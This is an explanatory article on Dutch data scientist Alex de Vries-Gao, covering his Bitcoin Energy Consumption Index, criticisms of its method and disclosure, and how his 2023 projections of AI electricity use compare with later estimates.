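# Alex de Vries-Gao: his career and his research on the energy use of Bitcoin and AI

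## Who is Alex de Vries-Gao, and what has his career been?

Alex de Vries-Gao is a Dutch economist and data scientist who estimates the environmental impact of digital technology. In 2014 he founded the website Digiconomist, where since late 2016 he has published the Bitcoin Energy Consumption Index, a running estimate of the Bitcoin network's electricity use. In 2023 he turned to artificial intelligence, and he has since estimated the electricity use, carbon emissions, water use and electronic waste of AI hardware. He published his earlier work under the name Alex de Vries.

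Journalists quote him largely because there are no direct measurements of how much energy Bitcoin and AI use. Bitcoin runs on privately owned machines all over the world, and there is no central register of them or their power use, as he points out on the page that hosts Digiconomist's *Bitcoin Energy Consumption Index*. The large technology companies do not publish separate energy and water figures for their AI systems, according to VU Amsterdam's *AI's hidden carbon and water footprint* (2025), a university news item about one of his studies. De Vries-Gao makes estimates from indirect evidence and usually compares them with figures for a familiar place. In 2024 he compared Bitcoin's electricity use with Poland's on the index page, and in 2025 he compared AI's possible carbon emissions with New York City's. A conference biography, VivaTech's *Alex de Vries* (2022), lists the BBC, the *Financial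 Times*, the *New York Times*, Reuters and Bloomberg among the outlets that had featured his work by then.

### Digiconomist, PwC and the Bitcoin index

De Vries earned an MSc in Economics and Business at Erasmus University Rotterdam in 2011 and started Digiconomist in 2014. In 2015 he joined the Experience Center of the accounting and consulting firm PwC as a specialist in blockchains, the shared ledgers that record transactions in cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin. These dates come from the author's note to *Renewable Energy Will Not Solve Bitcoin's Sustainability Problem*, his 2019 article in the energy journal *Joule*.

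Digiconomist began as a blog about cryptocurrencies. Juan Ignacio Ibañez and Alexander Freier write in a footnote to *Can Bitcoin Stop Climate Change?* (2023), a review of the research on Bitcoin's energy use, that it was originally called "Dogeconomist" and covered Dogecoin, a cryptocurrency that started as a joke. De Vries's own note of 2019 gives only the later name. Nine years after the launch, the site's home page gave its founding objective as "exposing the unintended consequences of digital trends". This wording fits his later work, on AI as well as Bitcoin, better than it fits a cryptocurrency blog, and may well be more recent than the site.

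De Vries-Gao became known for his Bitcoin index, which estimates the energy used by Bitcoin mining. About every ten minutes, the network adds a new batch of transactions, called a block, to its ledger. Computers known as miners compete to supply it. Each miner assembles a candidate block and tries different values for a component called the nonce, because guessing is the only way to find one that makes the block meet the network's requirements. The first miner to find a valid block sends it to the others, which check it, accept it and discard their own candidates. The winner receives a fixed number of new coins plus the fees on the block's transactions, and the miners start on the next block. This process is called proof-of-work mining. The number of guesses per second is the hashrate, which de Vries-Gao's page gives in gigahashes, or billions of guesses, per second.

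Ibañez and Freier explain that, with similar hardware, a Bitcoin miner's chance of winning is proportional to the energy it spends. The system was designed this way so that nobody could take over the network cheaply by creating many fake identities. The software also adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle so that blocks keep arriving about every ten minutes, however many machines take part. Extra machines therefore raise the electricity bill without producing blocks any faster, and miners keep adding them as long as the rewards cover the cost. De Vries built his index on that link, using what miners earn to estimate what they can afford to spend on power.

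In the launch post on Digiconomist, he wrote that the index should raise awareness that proof-of-work was unsustainable. He said he wanted to encourage work on alternatives, not to discourage people from using Bitcoin, and he named proof-of-stake, a method in which coin owners create the blocks without a guessing race. The index was in beta for several months. Half a year after the launch, he announced a second index in *Introducing the Ethereum Energy Consumption Index*. Ethereum was then Bitcoin's main rival and also used proof-of-work. He later added an index for Dogecoin.

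From 2018 he also wrote for academic journals, at first with PwC, a large consultancy, as his affiliation. His day job there was in blockchain technology during the first years that he published the best-known critical estimate of Bitcoin's electricity use.

### The central bank and the university

De Vries then moved to De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, sometime between April 2019, when *Joule* still listed him at PwC, and 25 May 2021, when Bitcoin Magazine's *Elon Musk And The Dutch Central Bank's Misinformation Campaign* named DNB as his employer. The Dutch news site IO+ still called him a blockchain expert at PwC in an article about the high bitcoin price of early 2021. This suggests he moved late in that period, unless IO+ used an old description.

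An undated speaker page, Future Blockchain Summit's *Alex DeVries*, lists him as a data scientist in the central bank's Financial Economic Crime Unit, a more specific job than "central bank economist" suggests. The *Bitcoin Magazine* article, though hostile, also gives financial economic crime as his field. Neither source mentions him working on monetary policy or a digital euro.

During the same period he began doctoral research at the School of Business and Economics of Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam. His papers from 2022 and 2023 list the school, Digiconomist and the central bank as his affiliations. The biography attached to *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (2023), his first article on AI, describes him as a PhD candidate and the founder of Digiconomist, which it calls "a research company". The 2019 note had described Digiconomist as a blog.

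He was still using the name Alex de Vries in September 2024, when he gave a talk on digital currencies and AI that the Dutch organisation ECP recorded in *Webinar* (2024). He used the name de Vries-Gao on his papers from 2025, including *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (2025), which the journal *Patterns* put online that December. By 2025 he had moved from a business school at VU to the university's Institute for Environmental Studies.

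It is unclear whether he has received his doctorate. The latest biography that calls him a PhD candidate dates from October 2023. The university's December 2025 news item and myScience's *New estimate of AI e-waste*, a 2026 article about his study of discarded AI servers, both call him a data scientist, and the latter also calls him a "VU researcher". Neither uses a doctor's title, but this is weak evidence because a news item can easily omit one. The 2026 article doesn't mention the central bank, so it is also unclear whether he works there.

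### Power, energy and overhead

His figures come in two units that news reports often confuse. A gigawatt (GW) is a rate of electricity use, like a car's speed, while a terawatt-hour (TWh) is an amount of electricity, like the distance driven. A year has 8,760 hours, so a steady demand of one gigawatt adds up to 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours.

The conversion makes his numbers comparable. In 2024 the Digiconomist home page listed Bitcoin mining at more than 16 gigawatts, or at least 140 terawatt-hours a year. A copy of the index page from the same year shows 167.55 terawatt-hours, or about 19 gigawatts on average. The two figures need not conflict, because the index estimate changes from day to day with miners' income, and its annual figure is what the network would use in a year at the current rate.

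De Vries-Gao estimated that AI systems could require up to around 23 gigawatts in 2025, which VU Amsterdam compares to the average electricity consumption of the United Kingdom. At that rate all year, AI would use about 201 terawatt-hours. The total would be smaller if demand reached 23 gigawatts only towards the end of the year, or if the hardware stood idle part of the time.

Estimates of a data centre's electricity use can cover the whole site or only its computing equipment. The site uses more because the computers need cooling and the power supply uses electricity of its own. This overhead is measured by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the site's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment. If the equipment draws 10 megawatts (a megawatt is a thousandth of a gigawatt) and the whole site draws 12, the PUE is 1.2. Counting chips gives an estimate for the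 equipment alone, which has to be multiplied by a PUE to cover the site. De Vries argued on the index page that some early Bitcoin estimates were too low for a related reason. Researchers had multiplied the hashrate by the efficiency of a selection of machines, which left out cooling and unreliable hardware.

### The dispute over his employer

The article in Bitcoin Magazine is a guest post by a writer who uses the name Level39. It appeared shortly after Elon Musk announced that Tesla would stop accepting bitcoin for its cars because of the fossil fuels used in mining. Musk answered his critics on Twitter with three links. One led to an interview with de Vries and another to a piece that drew heavily on him. According to Level39, neither mentioned that he worked for a central bank.

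Level39 complains that neither de Vries nor most of the journalists who quote him regularly disclose the job, and that the Digiconomist site did not disclose it either. Level39 argues that the omission matters because DNB opposes Bitcoin and has interests of its own. In 2020 the bank required cryptocurrency firms to make customers prove that they controlled the address to which they withdrew coins. The rule was overturned in court after the company Bitonic complained. DNB was also helping to lead European work on central bank digital currencies, which Level39 considers another reason for its hostility. The post also calls de Vries "effectively a DNB lobbyist".

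That last step goes well beyond the evidence. Level39 offers nothing to show that the bank commissioned, paid for or steered the work on Digiconomist, or that de Vries had any part in the withdrawal rule. The order of events also counts against it, because de Vries held these views before the central bank hired him. He stated his objection to proof-of-work in the post that launched his index in 2016, and he was still at PwC in 2019 when he argued in *Joule* that renewable energy would not solve Bitcoin's problem.

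The narrower complaint, about disclosure, has more merit, because some introductions of De Vries left out his job at the bank. In 2022 VivaTech introduced him as the founder of "an independent research firm" and did not mention the bank. A podcast interview, Castro (2023), in *The Fintech Coffee Break Ep. 18*, opens by presenting him as the founder of Digiconomist. De Vries did not hide the job, though. His papers of 2022 and 2023 list the bank, and the speaker page from the Future Blockchain Summit puts it at the top.

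The biography with his 2023 article on AI also omits the bank, and VU's record of that article includes a declaration of no competing interests. The omission matters less there because a central bank has no obvious stake in the electricity use of chatbots. The link with Bitcoin is closer because checks on the customers of cryptocurrency firms are a tool against financial crime, which was his unit's field, even if his own duties lay elsewhere.

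De Vries has said little about the matter in public. In an interview in Energy Monitor, the reporter raised the accusation that his work was propaganda connected with his job at the bank. "Let's just say I have plenty of fans in the bitcoin space," he replied, adding that he had learned not to pay the criticism much attention. His reply does not address the point about disclosure, but the interview shows that at least one journalist mentioned his employer in print.

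The bank later published its own research on the subject. In January 2022 DNB's *Better insight into bitcoin's climate impact* (2022) announced a new method for measuring Bitcoin's carbon footprint. In *The carbon footprint of bitcoin*, Trespalacios and Dijk (2021) thank colleagues at the bank for an exchange of views, "in particular" de Vries and five others. They report 402 kilograms of carbon dioxide per Bitcoin transaction in 2020, about two-thirds of an average Dutch household's monthly emissions. Digiconomist regularly publishes footprints per transaction, and Level39 had attacked them as misleading, arguing that miners use no more electricity when a block holds more transactions. De Vries's subject therefore overlapped with his employer's business, which seems reason enough for a journalist to name the employer. But for the electricity figure, on which the rest of the study depends,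 Trespalacios and Dijk used a University of Cambridge index instead of de Vries's. They give his as an alternative and explain how the methods differ. Their choice seems to count against the claim that the bank was using his numbers as a lobbying tool.

If de Vries's employer gives him a conflict of interest, readers have a reason to check his figures, but showing that they are wrong requires examining his method. The blogger mrb did this in *Serious faults in Digiconomist's Bitcoin Energy Consumption Index*. He objected to de Vries's assumption that miners spend a fixed 60 per cent of their revenue on electricity, and calculated that the index overstated Bitcoin's consumption by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.8. Whether mrb was right depends on what miners actually spend on electricity.

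## How did he estimate Bitcoin's electricity use, and did the estimates hold up?

De Vries published his method in the journal *Joule* in May 2018, a year and a half after he launched the index. In the commentary, *Bitcoin's Growing Energy Problem*, he estimated that the network was using at least 2.55 gigawatts and expected its demand to move towards 7.67 gigawatts. For comparison, he put Ireland's demand at 3.1 gigawatts and Austria's at 8.2.

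### The floor and the forecast

The lower figure comes from the hashrate. Nobody can observe the hashrate directly, but it follows from the difficulty of the puzzle and the time miners take to find blocks. In mid-March 2018 it was about 26 quintillion guesses a second, or 26 billion gigahashes. The most efficient machine in de Vries's list, the Antminer S9 from the Chinese manufacturer Bitmain, drew 1,372 watts to make 14 trillion guesses a second. That works out at 0.098 joules per gigahash. If every miner had used an S9, the network would have needed:

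26 billion gigahashes per second × 0.098 joules = 2.55 billion watts, or 2.55 GW

Actual use had to be higher than this minimum, because many miners had less efficient machines and the calculation leaves out cooling. De Vries tried to estimate cooling from press reports about a Bitmain site in Inner Mongolia. The machines there should have drawn about 32 megawatts, and reporters put the site's total at either 33 or 40. The higher figure implies a PUE (total power divided by the machines' power) of 1.25, which would raise the minimum only to about 3.2 gigawatts. The mix of machines matters far more. As an extreme case, de Vries noted that matching the hashrate of a single S9 would take more than half a million PlayStation 3 consoles, drawing 40 megawatts.

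For the forecast he started from miners' income. Following the researcher Adam Hayes, he assumed that competition would push miners' costs up until they matched it. On 16 March 2018 miners collected about 1,837 coins, 37 of them in fees, at an average price of $8,351. That made $15.34 million for the day. De Vries assumed that 60 per cent of this would eventually go on electricity, at 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour:

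- $15.34 million × 0.60 = $9.20 million a day for electricity
- $9.20 million ÷ $0.05 = 184 million kilowatt-hours a day
- 184 million kilowatt-hours ÷ 24 hours = 7.67 million kilowatts, or 7.67 GW

The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, for example, it would be 3.8 gigawatts.

Hayes had ignored the cost of hardware, since a miner who already owns a machine will run it as long as it earns more than the power it uses. De Vries thought this too simple, because miners must buy new machines in the long run. He therefore worked out what an S9 costs over its whole life:

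| Lifetime | Production cost | Electricity cost | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $500 | $601 | 54.6% |
| 1.5 years | $500 | $901 | 64.3% |
| 2 years | $500 | $1,202 | 70.6% |

He settled on 60 per cent based on this. The $500 is also an estimate, by the Bitcoin developer Jimmy Song, who estimated that the chips cost almost $300 per machine and used his own judgement for the rest.

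De Vries used the S9's production cost because he was describing an end state in which competition has removed all profit, even Bitmain's. Miners were then paying about $1,900 for an S9, and using that price in the same calculation lowers electricity's share of costs over two years to 39 per cent and the forecast to about 5 gigawatts.

De Vries expected miners' electricity spending to reach 60 per cent of their revenue, but not at once. Manufacturers need time to build more machines after a sharp rise in the price of bitcoin, so his index assumed a delay of around a year. He therefore applied the 60 per cent to revenue averaged over a long period. In the comments under a critique by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Marc Bevand, de Vries told Bevand that in early March 2018 the index put electricity costs at $2.6 billion a year, while miners were earning at a rate of $9.4 billion a year. By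 those figures, miners were spending 28 per cent of their revenue on electricity.

### The check against chip orders

De Vries also asked whether manufacturers could build enough machines to reach 7.67 gigawatts within the year. Bitmain kept its output secret, so he looked at its chip supplier, TSMC of Taiwan. Morgan Stanley analysts estimated that Bitmain had ordered 15,000 to 20,000 wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, per month for the first quarter of 2018. Each wafer yielded enough chips for about 27 mining machines. At 20,000 wafers a month, Bitmain could make up to 6.5 million S9 mining machines in a year, which would together draw 8.92 gigawatts. De Vries called this the first estimate of mining machine production based on chip supply numbers. In 2025 he used TSMC's output again, this time to count AI chips.

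The check showed only that 7.67 gigawatts was feasible, not that it was likely. De Vries used the top of Morgan Stanley's range, and the bottom gives only 6.7 gigawatts. He also extrapolated one quarter's orders to the whole year, though he granted that some machines might arrive too late. But Bitmain claimed only 70 per cent of the market, so its rivals would have added to the total. The larger weakness is that chip orders depend on the price of bitcoin, which fell by 80 per cent between December 2017 and December 2018.

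### Bevand and the averaging period

Bevand estimated Bitcoin's electricity use from the machines on the market and their efficiency. His best guess for 11 January 2018 was 18.4 terawatt-hours a year, within a range of 14.2 to 27.5, while de Vries's index stood at 40.2. Bevand also calculated that electricity costs were between 6.3 and 38.6 per cent of lifetime revenue for machines released between December 2014 and March 2018, and 12.3 per cent for the S9. He argued that de Vries's figure of 60 per cent for this share was too high because most miners paid two to four times the production cost for their machines and still made large profits.

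De Vries agreed that mining was profitable at the time, but said Bevand had shown only that. He argued that high profits would lead miners to keep adding machines until the profits disappeared. He also thought the retail price didn't matter in the long run, because if miners refused to pay $2,300 for an S9, Bitmain could cut the price or run the machine itself. Bevand replied that miners were paying such prices, so an estimate of current use had to include those prices.

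Both arguments are reasonable economics, but they apply to different dates, and de Vries was not consistent about which date he meant. In *Joule* he gave 7.67 gigawatts as a possible future level. On the day the article appeared, his index put current use at 67.1 terawatt-hours a year, which is 7.66 gigawatts. Bevand pointed out the contradiction. He also revealed that he had refereed the article for the journal and had asked de Vries to limit the claim to the future. De Vries's only answer in that thread was that a new index from the University of Cambridge had shown that the "serious faults" were greatly exaggerated.

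If 60 per cent is a long-run target, the estimate of current use depends on how many days of revenue are averaged. De Vries kept changing this number. According to Bevand, it rose from 60 days in May 2017 to 439 by March 2018, and at that month's prices the longer period halved the estimate. De Vries said the period depended on how volatile the price was and gave Bevand a formula, but Bevand found it too vague to reproduce.

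The index also stood at exactly 73.12 terawatt-hours from the end of July to mid-November 2018, and again from July 2019 until at least January 2020. Bitcoin's price varied by more than 40 per cent during the first period. De Vries told Bevand that he sometimes "adjusts things manually", so part of the published series must be his own judgement, which readers of the daily figure had no way of knowing.

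De Vries tried to leave the discussion, saying that he and Bevand were only arguing over "whether Bitcoin's energy consumption is insane or even more insane". The exchange continued and became bitter. De Vries accused Bevand of slander and asked him whether his investments included mining. Bevand did not answer that question in his next comment.

### Koomey and the systematic review

Jonathan Koomey, an American researcher who had studied the electricity use of computers for more than two decades, sided with Bevand. His October 2018 report, *Talking Sense About Bitcoin Electricity Use*, objected to estimating electricity use, a physical quantity, from volatile prices and assumptions about miners' behaviour. Koomey trusted Bevand's figures more because they were based on technical details of real machines. The two series did agree on the trend, both growing roughly fourfold between February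 2017 and January 2018.

In *Estimating Bitcoin Electricity Use*, Koomey (2019) concluded that de Vries's numbers were consistently about twice as high as the more credible estimates. His report has a weakness as an independent test, because Coin Center, which advocates for cryptocurrencies, paid for it, and Bevand both reviewed it and produced one of the three estimates that Koomey called credible. Koomey also noted that none of the studies he compared appeared to include cooling and other overhead, which might add 5 to 20 per cent, although he described de Vries's 60 per cent as covering them. Overhead accounts for some of the gap, but much less than a factor of two.

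Sai and Vranken (2022) later assessed 128 studies in a broader review, *Promoting Rigour in Blockchain's Energy & Environmental Footprint Research*. Harald Vranken had written another of the three estimates Koomey considered credible. Sai and Vranken called de Vries's approach "of questionable scientific rigor", and criticised in particular the 60 per cent ratio and its underlying assumption that machines last one to two years. Miners were still using the S9 at the end of 2021, which suggests a life of four or five years.

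Their evidence on machine lifetimes is good, but it doesn't show that he overestimated. A machine that runs for longer uses more electricity for the same purchase price. A four-year life would raise electricity's share in de Vries's own calculation to 83 per cent, which would increase his forecast. The argument that 60 per cent is too high must therefore be based on what miners paid for machines and how much profit they kept, as Bevand had argued. Sai and Vranken also write that the 2018 commentary does not build on existing theory, which seems inconsistent with de Vries's use of Hayes.

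Sai and Vranken's criticism of his record-keeping is better supported. De Vries published no clear log of changes to his model, whereas the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Change Log* has dated entries back to the launch of the Cambridge index in July 2019. The Digiconomist page did date a few changes, such as the removal of Bitcoin Cash, a Bitcoin offshoot, in October 2019, but an archived copy from January 2021 has no history of the averaging period. Sai and Vranken also criticised Cambridge for a cooling assumption that nobody could verify and for overcounting an old Bitmain mining machine. Both indexes assumed an electricity price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour without traceable evidence.

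### Energy per transaction

De Vries also divided his totals by the roughly 200,000 transactions Bitcoin handled each day. This gave at least 300 kilowatt-hours per transaction in early 2018, and potentially more than 900 by the end of that year. By January 2021 the Digiconomist page listed 628 kilowatt-hours, about three weeks' electricity for an average American household, and included a per-transaction comparison with the card network Visa.

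In its 2019 commentary *Bitcoin energy use*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) called such comparisons "not meaningful" because a fuller block takes no more electricity to mine. Level39 gave the same reason. Sai and Vranken also advise researchers against the comparisons.

De Vries's division is correct as an average, and it is a fair way to measure how much electricity Bitcoin uses for the payments it delivers. But an additional payment adds almost nothing to the total, and readers can easily mistake the 628 kilowatt-hours for that added amount. The average also treats payments as Bitcoin's only product, although many owners hold bitcoin as a store of value.

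### The Cambridge index and the 2018 forecast

When Cambridge Judge Business School (2019) announced its index, it put Bitcoin's use at about 50 terawatt-hours a year. Cambridge estimated which machines miners could run at a profit and combined their efficiency with the hashrate, an approach close to Bevand's. De Vries's figures from the preceding 18 months were well above this and other estimates:

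| Date | De Vries's index (TWh a year) | Other estimate (TWh a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2018 | 40 | 18 (Bevand) |
| Mid-2018 | 67 (16 May) | 44 (Koomey, for 30 June) |
| August to November 2018 | 73 | 45 (IEA, for the whole of 2018) |
| July 2019 | 73 | 50 (Cambridge Judge Business School) |

De Vries saw Cambridge's new index as a vindication. On his Digiconomist page, he described the two indexes as "mostly in perfect agreement with each other". That was wrong for 2018, when his index averaged 51 per cent above Cambridge's by Bevand's count. The claim was more defensible by the time Cambridge's index launched. Bitcoin Magazine's *The Cost of Sound Money* reported a live Cambridge reading of 7.5 gigawatts and an annual figure of 53 terawatt-hours. A year at 7.5 gigawatts would be 66 terawatt-hours, only a little below de Vries's estimate of 73.

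Cambridge later found that its own method could overestimate electricity use. Neumueller (2023), in *Bitcoin electricity consumption*, explains that the original model gave equal weight to every profitable machine type less than five years old, so it counted too many old, inefficient machines when mining was very lucrative. The correction lowered the estimate for 2021 from 104 to 89 terawatt-hours and for 2022 from 105.3 to 95.5. It made little difference before 2021, so de Vries's figures for 2018 still look too high, but his later ones may not be. In January 2021 his index stood at 78 terawatt-hours, below even the revised Cambridge figure for that year, although a reading from one month is hard to compare with an annual total.

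De Vries had thought Bitcoin could reach 7.67 gigawatts in 2018. By his own index it had almost done so in May, but the other estimates for that year are lower. Koomey gives about 5 gigawatts for the end of June, and the IEA total for 2018 works out at an average of 5.1. The IEA's estimate for the first half of 2019 implies 6.7 gigawatts, and the revised Cambridge figure for 2021 implies 10.2. The network therefore probably passed 7.67 gigawatts between mid-2019 and 2021, at least several months later than he had suggested.

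The fall in Bitcoin's price explains much of the delay. By January 2019 miners were earning at a rate of $2.3 billion a year, less than half the rate of March 2018. Sixty per cent of that would pay for only 3.2 gigawatts, so the level de Vries expected miners to move towards was now below what they were already using. He could use his method to estimate how much electricity a given income would eventually support, but not to forecast that income.

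The Dutch central bank and the IEA both cited this work. The IEA's analysis listed the 2018 commentary and the index among its sources but relied on other data for its own total.

### The later cryptocurrency papers

De Vries later wrote about other environmental costs of mining. In a 2019 article on renewable energy, he argued that miners need power all year round, while hydropower is seasonal. In Sichuan, a Chinese province popular with miners, average generating capacity in the wet season is three times that of the dry season, according to Digiconomist. De Vries concluded that miners would fall back on fossil fuels for the rest of the year. The extent of their reliance on fossil fuels was disputed. The IEA cited an analysis that put the renewable share of Bitcoin's electricity at 74 per cent or more in 2019, while miners who answered a Cambridge survey in 2020 reported 39 per cent.

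With the economist Christian Stoll, he estimated in *Bitcoin's Growing E-Waste Problem* (2021) that the network was producing about 31,000 tonnes of electronic waste a year. This is at the low end of the 30,000 to 60,000 tonnes that Neumueller gives as the range of estimates in 2023. If miners keep their machines for the three to five years that the industry reports, they produce less waste, but electricity makes up a larger share of their costs, which raises the estimate of electricity use.

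In September 2022 Ethereum replaced proof-of-work with proof-of-stake, a change de Vries had been urging Bitcoin to make since 2016. In *Cryptocurrencies on the Road to Sustainability* (2022), he calculated that the switch had cut Ethereum's electricity demand by at least 99.84 per cent. It also left the owners of Ethereum mining hardware looking for other uses for it, including AI. His last major cryptocurrency paper before he focused on AI's resource use was *Bitcoin's Growing Water Footprint* (2023). He estimated that Bitcoin used nearly 1.6 trillion litres of water in 2021, including the water that power stations consumed to generate its electricity.

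## Why did he turn to AI in 2023, and what did he predict?

De Vries turned to AI because it reminded him of Bitcoin. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it passed 100 million users within two months. In *The Obscene Energy Demands of A.I.*, a New Yorker article, Kolbert (2024) quotes him as seeing the "potential to have a similar growth trajectory in the coming years". He felt he had to make people aware of it, and he added an "AI sustainability" tab to the Digiconomist site. On a podcast, *Energy use and AI with Alex de Vries, Digiconomist*, he said AI could go from using almost none of the world's electricity to using half a per cent within five years, much as Bitcoin had done.

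His first article on the subject was a four-page commentary that *Joule* put online on 10 October 2023. It was directly linked to his earlier work on Ethereum, because the hardware that Ethereum's miners no longer needed included many graphics processing units (GPUs), versatile chips that can also run AI models. De Vries had estimated that Ethereum's power demand fell by at most 9.21 gigawatts. A cryptocurrency news site suggested that 20 per cent of the chips could move to AI, which would shift up to 1.84 gigawatts, or 16.1 terawatt-hours a year. He had no count of the chips that had moved, but this upper limit was nearly twice the most he calculated for all the AI servers that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would deliver in 2023.

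### A chatbot in every Google search

Most earlier research on AI's energy use dealt with training, in which a model's parameters are adjusted using large amounts of data. De Vries thought that running the finished model, known as inference, might matter more. Training GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI developed ChatGPT, took an estimated 1,287 megawatt-hours. The research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated how many servers ChatGPT needed in early 2023, and at full power those servers would use 564 megawatt-hours a day. At that rate, ChatGPT would use as much electricity in less than three days as GPT-3's training did. De Vries left open whether inference generally uses more electricity than training, because an open research model called BLOOM had used far less in operation than in training.

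His worst case was a ChatGPT-like system answering every Google search. SemiAnalysis had estimated that this would take 512,821 Nvidia servers with eight GPUs each:

- 512,821 servers × 6.5 kilowatts = 3.33 gigawatts
- 3.33 gigawatts × 24 hours = 80 gigawatt-hours a day
- 80 gigawatt-hours × 365 days = 29.2 terawatt-hours a year

That is about as much as Ireland uses. All of Google used 18.3 terawatt-hours in 2021, and AI accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of that. A second firm, New Street Research, thought 400,000 servers would be enough, which lowers the result to 22.8 terawatt-hours.

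De Vries said this was unlikely to happen soon, because Nvidia could not build that many servers quickly and they would cost Google about $100 billion. Spread over three years, that is $33 billion a year, and he put Google Search's operating profit at about $42 billion. Electricity and other costs could use up the rest of that profit. "It's not going to happen like that," he told Scientific American in the interview *The AI Boom Could Use a Shocking Amount of Electricity*. He kept the example because it showed how much more electricity an ordinary online task could need with generative AI.

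### Three watt-hours per request

Google handled up to nine billion searches a day, so the two server estimates work out at 6.9 to 8.9 watt-hours per request. Other people went on to repeat a lower figure of about 3 watt-hours. De Vries calculated it by multiplying Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 watt-hours per search by ten, because the chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, had said in February 2023 that an exchange with a language model would probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search.

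This estimate is rough, because the chairman was talking about cost rather than energy and the search figure was 14 years old. De Vries supported it with the estimate that ChatGPT's servers used 564 megawatt-hours a day to answer 195 million requests, or at most 2.9 watt-hours per request. BLOOM had averaged 3.96 watt-hours per request.

In 2025 the research group Epoch AI redid the estimate and got 0.3 watt-hours for a typical query to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It traced most of the difference to the assumed length of the exchange. SemiAnalysis had assumed answers of 2,000 tokens (word fragments), or about 1,500 words. Epoch AI assumed 500 tokens, still longer than the average answer in a large set of real conversations. It also assumed newer chips, a somewhat smaller model and servers drawing 70 per cent of their maximum power. BLOOM's operators ran it for research, with few requests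 and without the usual practice of processing many at once.

Figures from the companies are close to Epoch AI's. Jeff Dean, chief scientist at Google DeepMind, announced in 2025 that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including idle machines and cooling. OpenAI's chief executive gave 0.34 for an average ChatGPT query but didn't explain how he got it, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). The median in a 2026 Microsoft Research study was 0.31, according to a summary by the software firm IntuitionLabs. So 3 watt-hours is now about ten times too high for an ordinary question. At 0.24 watt-hours each, nine billion requests a day would use 0.8 terawatt-hours a year instead of 29.

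De Vries was less clearly wrong about 2023. Google also reported that the energy per prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year. Ritchie (2025), in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?*, points out that a prompt must therefore have used about 9 watt-hours a year earlier (33 times 0.24 is closer to 8). This is within or near the range de Vries had calculated for Google. But Epoch AI's objection about the length of answers also applies to 2023, so his figure for ChatGPT was probably too high even then.

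The median is also a poor guide to heavy use. The Microsoft study estimates 3.91 watt-hours for a long, reasoning-style answer. Our World in Data quotes 2026 estimates from the IEA of 1.1 watt-hours for a standard request to an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks for its user) and around 50 for one that involves reasoning. Both IEA figures cover only the GPUs. If people give AI enough long tasks, the average request could use more than 3 watt-hours even while simple questions use a tenth of that.

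### The projection for 2027

De Vries called it "more pragmatic" to start from Nvidia's sales. The company had about 95 per cent of the market for AI servers in 2023. He multiplied its expected deliveries by the rated power of two of its eight-GPU servers, 6.5 kilowatts for the older model and 10.2 for the newer one:

| | 2023 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia servers delivered | 100,000 | 1.5 million |
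| Power at full load | 0.65 to 1.02 GW | 9.75 to 15.3 GW |
| Electricity in a year | 5.7 to 8.9 TWh | 85.4 to 134 TWh |

He described the 2023 amount as "almost negligible" next to the 205 terawatt-hours that the world's data centres used. The 1.5 million figure came from press coverage of an analyst's forecast. De Vries thought the industry was on track to reach it, but expected supply to stay tight for several years. Nvidia depended on a TSMC process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which joins processor and memory in one package, and TSMC's new plant for it would not reach volume production until 2027.

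He pointed out that servers would probably run below full load, which would lower the total, and that he had left out cooling, which would raise it. He told Scientific American that cooling might add about 10 per cent at Google but 50 per cent at an average data centre, and he did not know where the servers would go.

He did not discuss a larger gap in the calculation. Scientific American gives the 1.5 million as shipments per year. If that is right, the calculation covers only the machines Nvidia delivers in 2027 and omits other makers' chips and the machines that customers bought earlier and still use. It would then not be an estimate of AI's total electricity use, although de Vries introduced it as a projection of "worldwide AI-related electricity consumption" and journalists reported it that way.

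De Vries's article ends by advising readers to temper both overly optimistic and overly pessimistic expectations. The headlines were less balanced. The New York Times used "A.I. Could Soon Need as Much Electricity as an Entire Country", according to the blog post *AI as energy hog* (2023), though the article itself called the projection a "middle-ground scenario" and put it at about 0.5 per cent of the world's electricity. Popular Science's *AI could consume as much energy as Argentina annually by 2027* reported that consumption "could top 134 TWh", although 134 was the top of his range. The American Public Power Association, a trade body for utilities, included both the "almost negligible" figure for 2023 and the warning about extremes. De Vries partly contributed to the alarm himself. He made the comparison with Ireland, and when Scientific American asked why AI's energy use mattered, he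 began with the Google scenario before saying it would not happen.

### How the projection has fared

Server counts are now a poor test of de Vries's prediction, because Nvidia sells most of its newest chips in racks of 72. AI News NQ Analysis' *Global AI Server Shipments to Reach 3.7 Million Units This Year* (2026) attributes the 3.7 million figure, and growth of more than 50 per cent, to the market research firm TrendForce. That total would be more than twice de Vries's number, but it covers all makers. The growth rate is also hard to reconcile with TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026), which forecasts growth of just over 28 per cent.

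Counting chips is safer. With eight GPUs each, 1.5 million servers would hold 12 million GPUs. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped seven million GPUs of its two latest generations outside China by October 2025. Those shipments took about three years, so 12 million in 2027 alone would still be a steep increase.

By other measures, growth has been faster than forecast. Duprey (2026), in *The 1 Number That Shows Why Nvidia Is Not Done Growing*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia shipped computing power equal to 2.96 million H100s, the GPUs in de Vries's newer server, in the last quarter of 2025. That is a rate of almost 12 million a year, two years ahead of the forecast, although newer chips need less electricity for the same amount of computing. The analyst behind the 1.5 million figure also spoke of $300 billion in AI revenue by 2027. Nvidia took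 in $107.6 billion from data centres in just the quarter ending in October 2026.

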